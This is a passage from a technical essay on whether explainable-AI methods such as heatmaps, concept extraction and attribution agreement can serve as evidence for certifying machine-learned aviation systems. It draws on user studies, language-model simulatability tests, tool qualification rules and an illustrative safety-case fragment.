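The participants were not engineers, spent five to eight minutes on the experiment and saw only fifteen examples. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. But testing one method on one task cost only about $50, so an applicant could afford to repeat the experiment with the people who will read the heatmaps.

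### Why the heatmaps didn't help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues used the Deletion metric to check whether the fox heatmaps were unfaithful, and found nothing unusual about the fox task. In the other two tasks, the least useful methods were among the best on Deletion. Overall, the relationship between fidelity and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Colin and colleagues warn that too much focus on fidelity may make explanations less useful.

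That warning goes further than the evidence. Deletion is sensitive to its baseline, and a different criterion might have ranked the same heatmaps differently, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. Six methods and three tasks also gave only 18 points to compare. Still, the result means an applicant can't use a good Deletion score to show that a heatmap will help its readers.

Another possibility is that the heatmaps were too complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves, and the fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the others.

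They favour the explanation that a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence, such as a fox's ears, but not what the evidence was. Concept methods try to overcome this limitation. To test the explanation, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and the fox regions looked very alike for every method. The correlation was strong, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, including the network used and how much participants already knew.

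A detector that confuses runways with taxiways would pose the same problem, because both are pale strips with painted lines. The heatmap could correctly highlight the strip in every image without helping the engineer predict the next mistake.

In his thesis, Fel similarly finds that attribution methods are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but "of little use" for understanding models in general. Concept methods such as CRAFT were one response. Another was to train networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right answers, which also made the networks more accurate.

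### Language models as stand-in users

Comparing many concept methods on many models would take a very large number of participants, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with language models. It tested explanations of text classifiers, including one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. GPT-4o-mini received a description of the task, usually with the classifier's most important concepts and some examples of its answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

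NMF, the factorisation that CRAFT uses, ranked first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent concepts, tied for second. PCA and the related method SVD ranked below giving no explanation. Unlike in the heatmap experiment, methods with better fidelity scores tended to be more useful.

Two of Google's Gemini models produced almost the same ranking in a smaller experiment, but this shows only agreement between language models. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank these methods the same way.

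The test itself also had a problem. When the stand-in was given the real class names, the explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because it could classify the biographies without them. The explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with anonymous labels.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, broadly reproduced the ranking but found that both versions of the test have shortcuts. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so a stand-in that always gave the true class would score 50%. On several datasets, stand-ins that knew only the names of the classes scored over 70%. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes.

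Explanations produced small gains with three of the four stand-ins and none with the fourth. Explanation quality seemed to matter little. For one set of medical occupations, SVD described "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a sparse autoencoder used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Anonymous labels didn't solve the problem. The researchers made up an explanation in which each concept was just the name of a class, and it beat every real method. The explanation contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but the stand-in could tell from it that "Class 0" meant "surgeon" and go back to classifying the biographies itself.

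The stand-ins in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at doing the task without them. Poché and colleagues recommend using harder tasks, more examples of the classifier's errors, several stand-ins and a check for leaked labels. With those precautions, an applicant could use language models to eliminate poor methods before a human study, but the models have not yet been validated as substitutes for the engineers or pilots who would read the explanations.

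### Engineers and maintenance staff

Evidence from industrial practice is scarce. Fel's thesis includes an application to FRSign, a dataset of French railway signals. But no public case from DEEL, SNCF or Confiance.ai (a French industrial programme on trustworthy AI) appears to measure whether engineers find more faults, or find them faster, with heatmaps than without. The husky result is encouraging, but participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted cues did not consistently reject faulty networks.

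*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real application, in aircraft maintenance. It describes a network trained to identify 19 kinds of fault in Cessna 172 light aircraft from recordings of 15 engine and electrical sensors, with 77% accuracy. The researchers want to give mechanics an "evidence chain" that shows which sensor behaved abnormally and when.

They computed explanations with the plain gradient, occlusion, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and averaged each method's scores over 30 correctly diagnosed flights per fault. They took the five highest-ranked sensors from each method and treated any sensor on all four lists as a high-confidence finding. For a faulty oil cooler, the four lists shared two cylinder temperatures and the main battery current. At least one sensor was on all four lists for 17 of the 19 faults. If each method had picked five sensors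 at random, this would have happened for only about three faults.

So the agreement is not a coincidence, but it could have causes other than fidelity. Three of the methods use gradients, and Occlusion and Integrated Gradients share a baseline of zero. After normalisation, zero is the sensor's lowest reading, so both may favour sensors that usually read well above their minimum. It is also unclear how Grad-CAM could rank sensors, since the paper's formula gives a score for each moment of the flight, not for each sensor.

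The methods agreed much less about timing. The table shows which parts of the flight each method marked as important for three faults, as percentages of the recording.

| Fault | Gradient | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked or failed cylinder | 41–90% | 12–22% | 0–66% | 16–90% |
| Low cylinder compression | 30–90% | 0–9% | 33–100% | 22–90% |
| Cracked or loose baffle | 23–90% | 78–87% | 0–93% | 20–90% |

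For low compression, occlusion marked only the first 9% of the flight, which none of the other three methods included. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early warning may be possible. By the standard they apply to sensors, however, the other methods would have failed to confirm this finding.

They also added noise to individual recordings. In their main example, the network's confidence fell from 0.854 to 0.339 and the explanations became more diffuse. They take this as evidence that the explanations reflect what the network uses, but the noise affected every sensor at once, and many methods would give a more diffuse result for a noisier input. The fault in this example was a leaking intake gasket, one of the two faults for which the four lists shared no sensor. A more direct test would replace only the agreed sensors' readings with those from a healthy flight, then do the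 same with other sensors, and compare the effects on the diagnosis.

Two methods can give the same scores and still mislead. Suppose a detector's output is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ is the tarmac and *x*₂ the approach lights, and both are visible, with values of 1. Either one is enough for the maximum output. The gradient is zero for both, and hiding either one changes nothing, so occlusion also scores both at zero. These scores suggest that neither region matters, yet hiding both reduces the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients would give each region 0.5, which is more informative.

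*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), a study of language models, treats agreement between explanation methods as a possible proxy for fidelity, but adds that methods that agree are "likely similarly (un)faithful". Disagreement also proves little, because methods measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) identifies this as the main cause of disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between popular methods and argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share settings such as the baseline. An applicant could reasonably use agreement to decide which sensors to test first, but would need the test results as evidence.

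Wei and colleagues did not test the explanations with mechanics. A trial would need to include wrong diagnoses, which make up nearly a quarter of the total, because a convincing explanation of one could send a mechanic to the wrong part of the engine.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots and controllers must decide when to follow a system and when to overrule it. They over-rely on it if they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation can have the attributes EASA asks for, such as clarity and good timing, and satisfy its users without improving their decisions. Experiments therefore need to measure user satisfaction and decision quality separately.

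*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies operators who use AI to detect attacks on drones. The researchers measure trust with a questionnaire and log each operator's decision before and after the operator sees the AI's interface. From these logs, they calculate how often operators correct a mistake after good advice and how often they keep a correct decision after bad advice.

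Suppose a pilot disagrees with a system 30 times, and the system is right in 20 of these cases. The pilot accepts the system's answer in 15 of the 20, and in 6 of the 10 where the system is wrong. The advice has corrected 15 mistakes and caused 6, a net gain of 9. A more persuasive explanation might raise the corrected mistakes to 18 and the caused mistakes to 9. The pilot would probably report more trust in the system, but the net gain would still be 9.

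*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) surveys earlier experiments and reports that explanations often increase over-reliance, even among experts. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, provided the confidence figures are accurate. Making people decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but they like the system less, so satisfaction can fall even as decisions improve.

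There is also some evidence that explanations help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested people on mazes, where the AI suggested an exit and the explanation showed a path to it. A person can check this explanation by following the path, whereas a pilot has no comparable way to check a heatmap. The researchers also deliberately used accurate explanations when the AI was right, so the results provide little evidence about unfaithful ones.

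Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for an emergency diversion. Some pilots used a system that recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Others used one that pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway, without recommending any. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had no AI. The versions with AI highlighted criteria that an airport barely met in yellow and those it failed in red.

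Continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and pilots accepted them better than recommendations alone. Combining the two sped up decisions. The researchers had also expected the hints to reduce over-reliance, but they don't list this among their main findings. Every version with AI had the highlights, so the experiment compares ways of supporting a decision and can't isolate the effect of explaining a recommendation. But it suggests that pilots may benefit more from relevant facts about the airports than from an explanation of how the model ranked them.

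Most other aviation work does not measure how explanations affect decisions. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) reviews uses of explanations in traffic management, drones and maintenance, but reports no experiment on whether explanations help professionals make better decisions.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. A display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent flagged a risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, which one called "basically nothing", and judged the agent too cautious. They could find this specific fault in the agent's reasoning because the display let them check its choice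 of aircraft against their own knowledge of the traffic. These were early design sessions that collected comments, so they don't establish whether controllers with the display would catch more of the agents' mistakes.

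## The case for and against explanations as certification evidence

How good an explanation has to be depends on how it will be used. An engineer can find a serious fault in a runway detector with a heatmap method that is often wrong, because a quick test will expose most of the method's false alarms. An applicant who submits heatmaps to show that the detector has no hidden faults needs the same method to be much more reliable.

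### Five uses of an explanation

| Use | What happens if the explanation is wrong | What it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Engineers waste a test, or miss a fault that later tests may catch | Right often enough to be worth the time |
| Supporting a claim about bias in the data | Engineers correct the wrong thing, or leave a bias in place | Right about the cues it marks |
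| Supporting a claim that unintended behaviour is absent | A fault enters service | Faithful and complete across the ODD |
| Informing an operator | A pilot makes a bad decision, with little time to check | Valid, clear and quick every time |
| Reconstructing an accident | Investigators name the wrong cause | Faithful for one input, and open to further tests |

Cima and colleagues give an example of the first use. A network built to detect aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training pictures showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a triangular part that looks rather like a cone. If a heatmap suggests that this resemblance caused the error, engineers can test the idea by showing the network more cones, so they don't have to trust the heatmap.

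As an example of data bias, Cima and colleagues cite the folklore story of a tank detector that had only learned to recognize the time of day. They point out that the training data broke the simple rule that each time of day should be equally common in pictures with and without a tank. Engineers can check that rule by counting pictures. An explanation adds something only if nobody thought to list the time of day as a parameter, but heatmaps have a poor record of exposing unsuspected cues.

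Pilots can't test an explanation in flight, so it has to be right when it appears. The software that computes it on board would itself be airborne software, with its own assurance level. An accident investigator has one stored image, a copy of the network and plenty of time to alter the image and rerun the network. The heatmap only has to suggest which parts to alter, though the cause of the network's output may be something missing from the image.

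The third use is the hardest, and it is also the one that would change certification most.

### The supporters' best case

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify trust in a learned model. Training data contain few examples of rare events, such as structural failures, so a model can score well overall and still fail in these critical cases. If an explanation shows that the model relies on a mechanism engineers recognise, they have some reason to expect it to work in untested conditions. Vinuesa and colleagues call this "trust by understanding", as opposed to "trust by performance", and compare it to structural inspection.

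Their framework for certification has three parts:

- comparing explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws;
- checking how explanations change under unfamiliar or extreme conditions, which may reveal a weakness before accuracy falls;
- treating inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain.

The argument about rare events is strong, because no applicant can collect enough images to test for a failure rate of one in a billion. But the framework suits some models better than others. Most of the paper's examples come from fluid mechanics, where an explanation can conflict with a physical law, whereas no conservation law applies to a heatmap of a runway. Inconsistent attributions are also ambiguous, since retraining experiments suggest that the attribution method sometimes causes them. The paper is an opinion piece with no certification trial, and Vinuesa and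 colleagues warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

Inspectors can test their equipment on metal parts with cracks of known size and measure how many it finds. An applicant could test heatmaps similarly by planting cues in copies of the detector, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers find from the heatmaps. Without such a figure, a certifier cannot tell how far to trust a clean heatmap.

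ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of a road vehicle's intended functions, offers a partial precedent. According to Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learned software to show that decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make the analysis a pass/fail criterion in validation or testing. This is more than EASA's guidance offers, but developers would still need to choose a criterion and show that their method can detect artefacts.

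Supporters could also appeal to existing practice in aviation. DO-178C gives credit for code reviews, although reviewers miss mistakes. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the standard depends on several verification "filters", which together catch more errors than one would. By this reasoning, an imperfect heatmap review could still be worth something, as long as it adds a filter rather than replacing one.

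### What a claim of absence needs

Suppose an applicant checks heatmaps for a large set of approach images, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the detector has no unintended behaviour. The argument needs four premises:

1. The heatmaps reflect what the detector computes.
2. The images checked speak for every approach in the ODD.
3. The applicant decided in advance what would count as a bad heatmap.
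4. The software that made the heatmaps works correctly.

The premise that heatmaps reflect the network's computation is not true in general. Some popular methods barely respond to the network's weights, and complete, linear methods such as Integrated Gradients can't in general show whether an output depends on a feature. The premise is easier to defend for a narrow claim, such as that an occlusion score is the drop in output when a particular patch replaces a particular region. Formal explanations can provide stronger support, but only around one image at a time.

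Imperfect heatmaps are much better at raising suspicion than at removing it. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the detector relies on an unwanted cue. A sound detector would pass their heatmap review 90% of the time, and a faulty one 60% of the time, because the heatmaps often miss the cue. By Bayes' rule,

P(faulty | pass) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

P(faulty | fail) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%

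A failed review raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 30%, which clearly justifies further tests. A passed review lowers it only to 7%. If just 5% of faulty detectors passed, a pass would lower the probability to 0.6%, which a certifier might well find useful. An applicant therefore most needs to know what share of faulty detectors pass, and fidelity metrics don't measure this.

Cima and colleagues similarly propose using explanation methods to test the null hypothesis that the model uses its data in a way that doesn't match the conditions of operation. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must gather enough evidence to reject the hypothesis. But clean heatmaps can justify rejecting it only if a faulty model would rarely produce them.

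**The images represent the whole ODD.** If *n* independent images show no problem, the true rate of problems is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean heatmaps would support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. Successive frames from one approach are too alike to count separately. Ordinary tests have the same statistical limit, but a computer can score them, while an engineer who spent a minute on each heatmap would need 50 hours to review 3,000. Cima and colleagues suggest sampling or automatic analysis for this reason.

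Conventional software avoids much of the problem because engineers can divide its inputs into classes that the code treats alike. A drift warning, for example, needs only a few test positions on each side of its threshold. An expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues called this assumption the "Uniformity Hypothesis" and observed that it fails for neural networks. The detector may treat two photographs differently even if they look equivalent to a person. Vinuesa and colleagues could reply that evidence of a sound mechanism applies to more than the images checked. That would favor explanations of the whole model over heatmaps, which each describe one output.

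**The criterion came first.** The applicant has the most control over this premise and could establish it with a dated protocol. Choosing the criterion is harder. If an applicant required 80% of each heatmap's importance to fall inside the runway's outline, a faithful heatmap could fail because the detector had legitimately used the horizon to locate the runway. A fair criterion therefore needs a list of features the detector is allowed to use, which the Stanford study of a runway network includes among its own missing steps.

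**The software works correctly.** Aviation already has a procedure for establishing this, called tool qualification.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. A detector can rely on the right strip of tarmac and still misclassify it, so the applicant would also have to show that every unintended behaviour involves relying on the wrong part of the image.

### Learning assurance as the explanation

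Cima and colleagues suggest that certifiers may already have a better explanation of the whole model. Because nobody can understand a network from its millions of weights, they propose an explanation made up of the training data, the W-shaped development process and the statistical argument that performance on test data will carry over to new data. An expert such as a pilot can examine the data, and a machine-learning specialist can follow the statistics. Cima and colleagues consider this explanation stronger than any global explanation available for complex human decisions.

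One objection is that this explains why the detector should rarely be wrong but not what it computes. Two detectors with the same data, process and test results would have the same "global explanation", even if one relied on the tarmac and the other on the approach lights.

Cima and colleagues reasonably answer that if the ODD includes unlit runways and the test data contain them in the right proportion, a detector that relies on the lights will do worse on the tests. This guarantee depends on the data representing the ODD, which they call a crucial assumption, and they see explanations as an extra way to discover that it is false. At one point they also describe correct data and learning assurance as a mathematical proof of the system's correctness, which is too strong because the statistical guarantees they rely on give probabilities of failure. Still, a certifier who had to choose between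 representative test data and a set of heatmaps should choose the data.

EASA's research has had similar priorities. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year project that looked for concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The project studied whether data are representative and whether models generalise and are robust, but explainability was not one of its main topics.

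### What fifteen experts expected

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts by video call about whether explanations could help with certification. All the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The researchers graded each person's knowledge of certification and explainable AI from 0 to 4, and all 15 scored at least 2 on both. They excluded two other interviews because those participants knew too little about one of the fields. The interviews followed a loose set of questions, and two coders sorted the answers into themes.

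The experts' good experiences came from development, where they had used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data better. Projects failed when the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them, and some methods gave results that nobody could reproduce. Many practitioners used SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

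The experts were divided over how useful explanations would be for certification. Some expected them to have little influence, either because certifiers can use other measures, such as performance thresholds, or because explanations of complicated systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others, including several who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help to find them. Even these experts often described explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal verification. Nearly all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

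The groups disagree less than they seem to, because a method can find some defects without showing that none remain. Fresz and colleagues conclude roughly the same thing. Certification needs comprehensive and correct information, while a developer can benefit from information that is neither.

Two of the experts raised the more specific problem that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standards, but assume that the evidence itself is true. A manufacturer could submit a misleading heatmap in good faith. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible today, or the certifier would have to examine how the manufacturer produced it.

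The study is small, and its participants are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had worked on aircraft. Fresz and colleagues believe that interviewing more experts like these would not have changed the result. That may be true of the range of opinions, but a sample drawn from the researchers' own contacts can't show how common each opinion is.

### Qualifying the software that makes the heatmaps

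In aviation, certifiers already examine some of the software that produces evidence. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. A tool doesn't need qualification if the applicant doesn't use it to show compliance with an objective.

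DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. The criterion a tool meets and the assurance level of the airborne software together determine its tool qualification level, from TQL-5 up to TQL-1. The levels in this table come from the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
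|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Automates a check, and the applicant also uses the result to drop or reduce a different step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could fail to detect an error, but criterion 2 doesn't apply | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks whether source code follows the project's coding rules falls under criterion 3. If the applicant used a proof tool on the code and then left out some of the tests, criterion 2 would apply.

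The criterion for Xplique would depend on what the applicant did with the heatmaps:

- **Looking for faults without claiming credit:** the library needs no qualification.
- **Automating one check:** suppose the applicant's plan requires engineers to hide regions of each image and record how the output changes, and Xplique does this for them. Criterion 3 applies.
- **Replacing a different check:** the applicant cites heatmaps that are dark over the approach lights as a reason to skip the tests with the lights off. Criterion 2 applies.
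- **Shaping the network:** engineers feed the heatmaps back into training, as one of Fresz and colleagues' experts hoped they would. Xplique could then help to insert an error, which points to criterion 1, unless later tests fully verify the trained network.

EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first, so criteria 2 and 3 would both currently lead to TQL-5. This is a fairly light burden, with 14 objectives compared with 76 at TQL-1, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. The applicant doesn't have to document the tool's development, so Xplique's origin as a doctoral student's side project would not rule it out. At levels A and B, criterion 2 would require TQL-4. Pothon says the applicant must then also describe all the tool's functions, detail its architecture and verify that it meets its requirements.

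Qualification at TQL-5 could show that Xplique calculates what its documentation describes. Engineers could test Xplique on small functions with known answers, such as 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃. But even if the calculations are correct, a heatmap may not reliably show what the detector relies on.

That problem reappears when the applicant writes the requirements for the tool. Pothon explains that DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, includes a check that these requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed. Engineers can test a requirement such as "the tool shall return the change in output when this patch replaces this region". To skip the tests with the lights off, however, the applicant would need a requirement closer to "the tool shall reveal any reliance on the lights". No current attribution method could be shown to meet that requirement in general.

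EASA described another way to avoid tool qualification in its September 2026 paper, writing that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". The passage concerns AI-based tools that approved organisations use, and Xplique is not obviously one, but DO-178C follows the same principle. It is less clear what counts as verifying a heatmap. A second program could recompute it, but that would check only the arithmetic. To verify what the heatmap suggests about the lights, engineers would have to run the detector with the lights off, which is the test the applicant wanted to skip.

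Recomputing is also harder than it sounds. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, argues that two tools are not truly dissimilar if they share components such as libraries, because the same error could affect both. Running Xplique and Captum on one PyTorch model would fail this test, since both would depend on PyTorch. Pothon adds that an unqualified tool with verified outputs earns less credit than a qualified one. (He is giving his own view, as the industry forum could not agree on the subject.)

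These rules predate machine learning, and the rules for learned components may differ. DO-330 lets each field set its own criteria. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### A modest place in a safety case

An applicant would have little public precedent to follow. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, research and proposed rules, but cites no approval that relied on explanations. The successes that Fresz and colleagues' experts reported came during development. An approval that relied on explanations may still exist, because much of what applicants and authorities exchange is confidential.

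Industrial proposals tend to give explanations a supporting role. In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) present a ten-step validation process from Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid. Their example is a network that uses 26 inputs, such as loads, to predict how close parts of a fuselage are to six kinds of structural failure. They suggest explanation methods could help engineers decide which inputs to leave out. Engineers can then test whether the smaller model still performs well, which would probably reveal a poor explanation.

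A safety case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. Explanations have a similar supporting role in the following fragment of a safety case for the runway detector. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector finds runways whose approach lights are off | 3,000 independent scenes, each rendered with the lights on and off, and no missed runways; a smaller set of real photographs with the lights off | Supports a miss rate below 0.1% in rendered scenes, with 95% confidence; the photographs test whether the rendering is realistic |
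| 2. The applicant searched for other unwanted cues and dealt with those it found | Heatmaps and concept lists under a protocol fixed in advance; reviewers who did not train the detector; a test of each suspected cue by altering it in the scene; a record of every result | In a trial on 20 networks with planted cues, the reviewers found 12 |
| 3. The aircraft remains safe if an unwanted cue is still present | The system safety assessment, checks on inputs and outputs, and a function whose failure has only minor effects | Does not depend on claim 2 |

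Claim 2 is about what the applicant did and doesn't imply that the detector uses no other unwanted cues. The trial gives the certifier a rough idea of how much the search could have missed. With 12 successes out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and real cues may be harder to find than planted ones. DO-178C also gives credit for work of this kind, since many of its objectives concern reviews and analyses that can't guarantee a fault-free result.

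If a certifier rejected every heatmap, claims 1 and 3 would still hold. The applicant would lose the credit for the search but keep any improvements that came from it, because a separate test had confirmed each cue before anyone retrained the detector. A strict certifier might still ask for Xplique to be qualified at TQL-5, because the tests verify only the cues that the heatmaps suggest, and nothing checks whether the heatmaps missed any.
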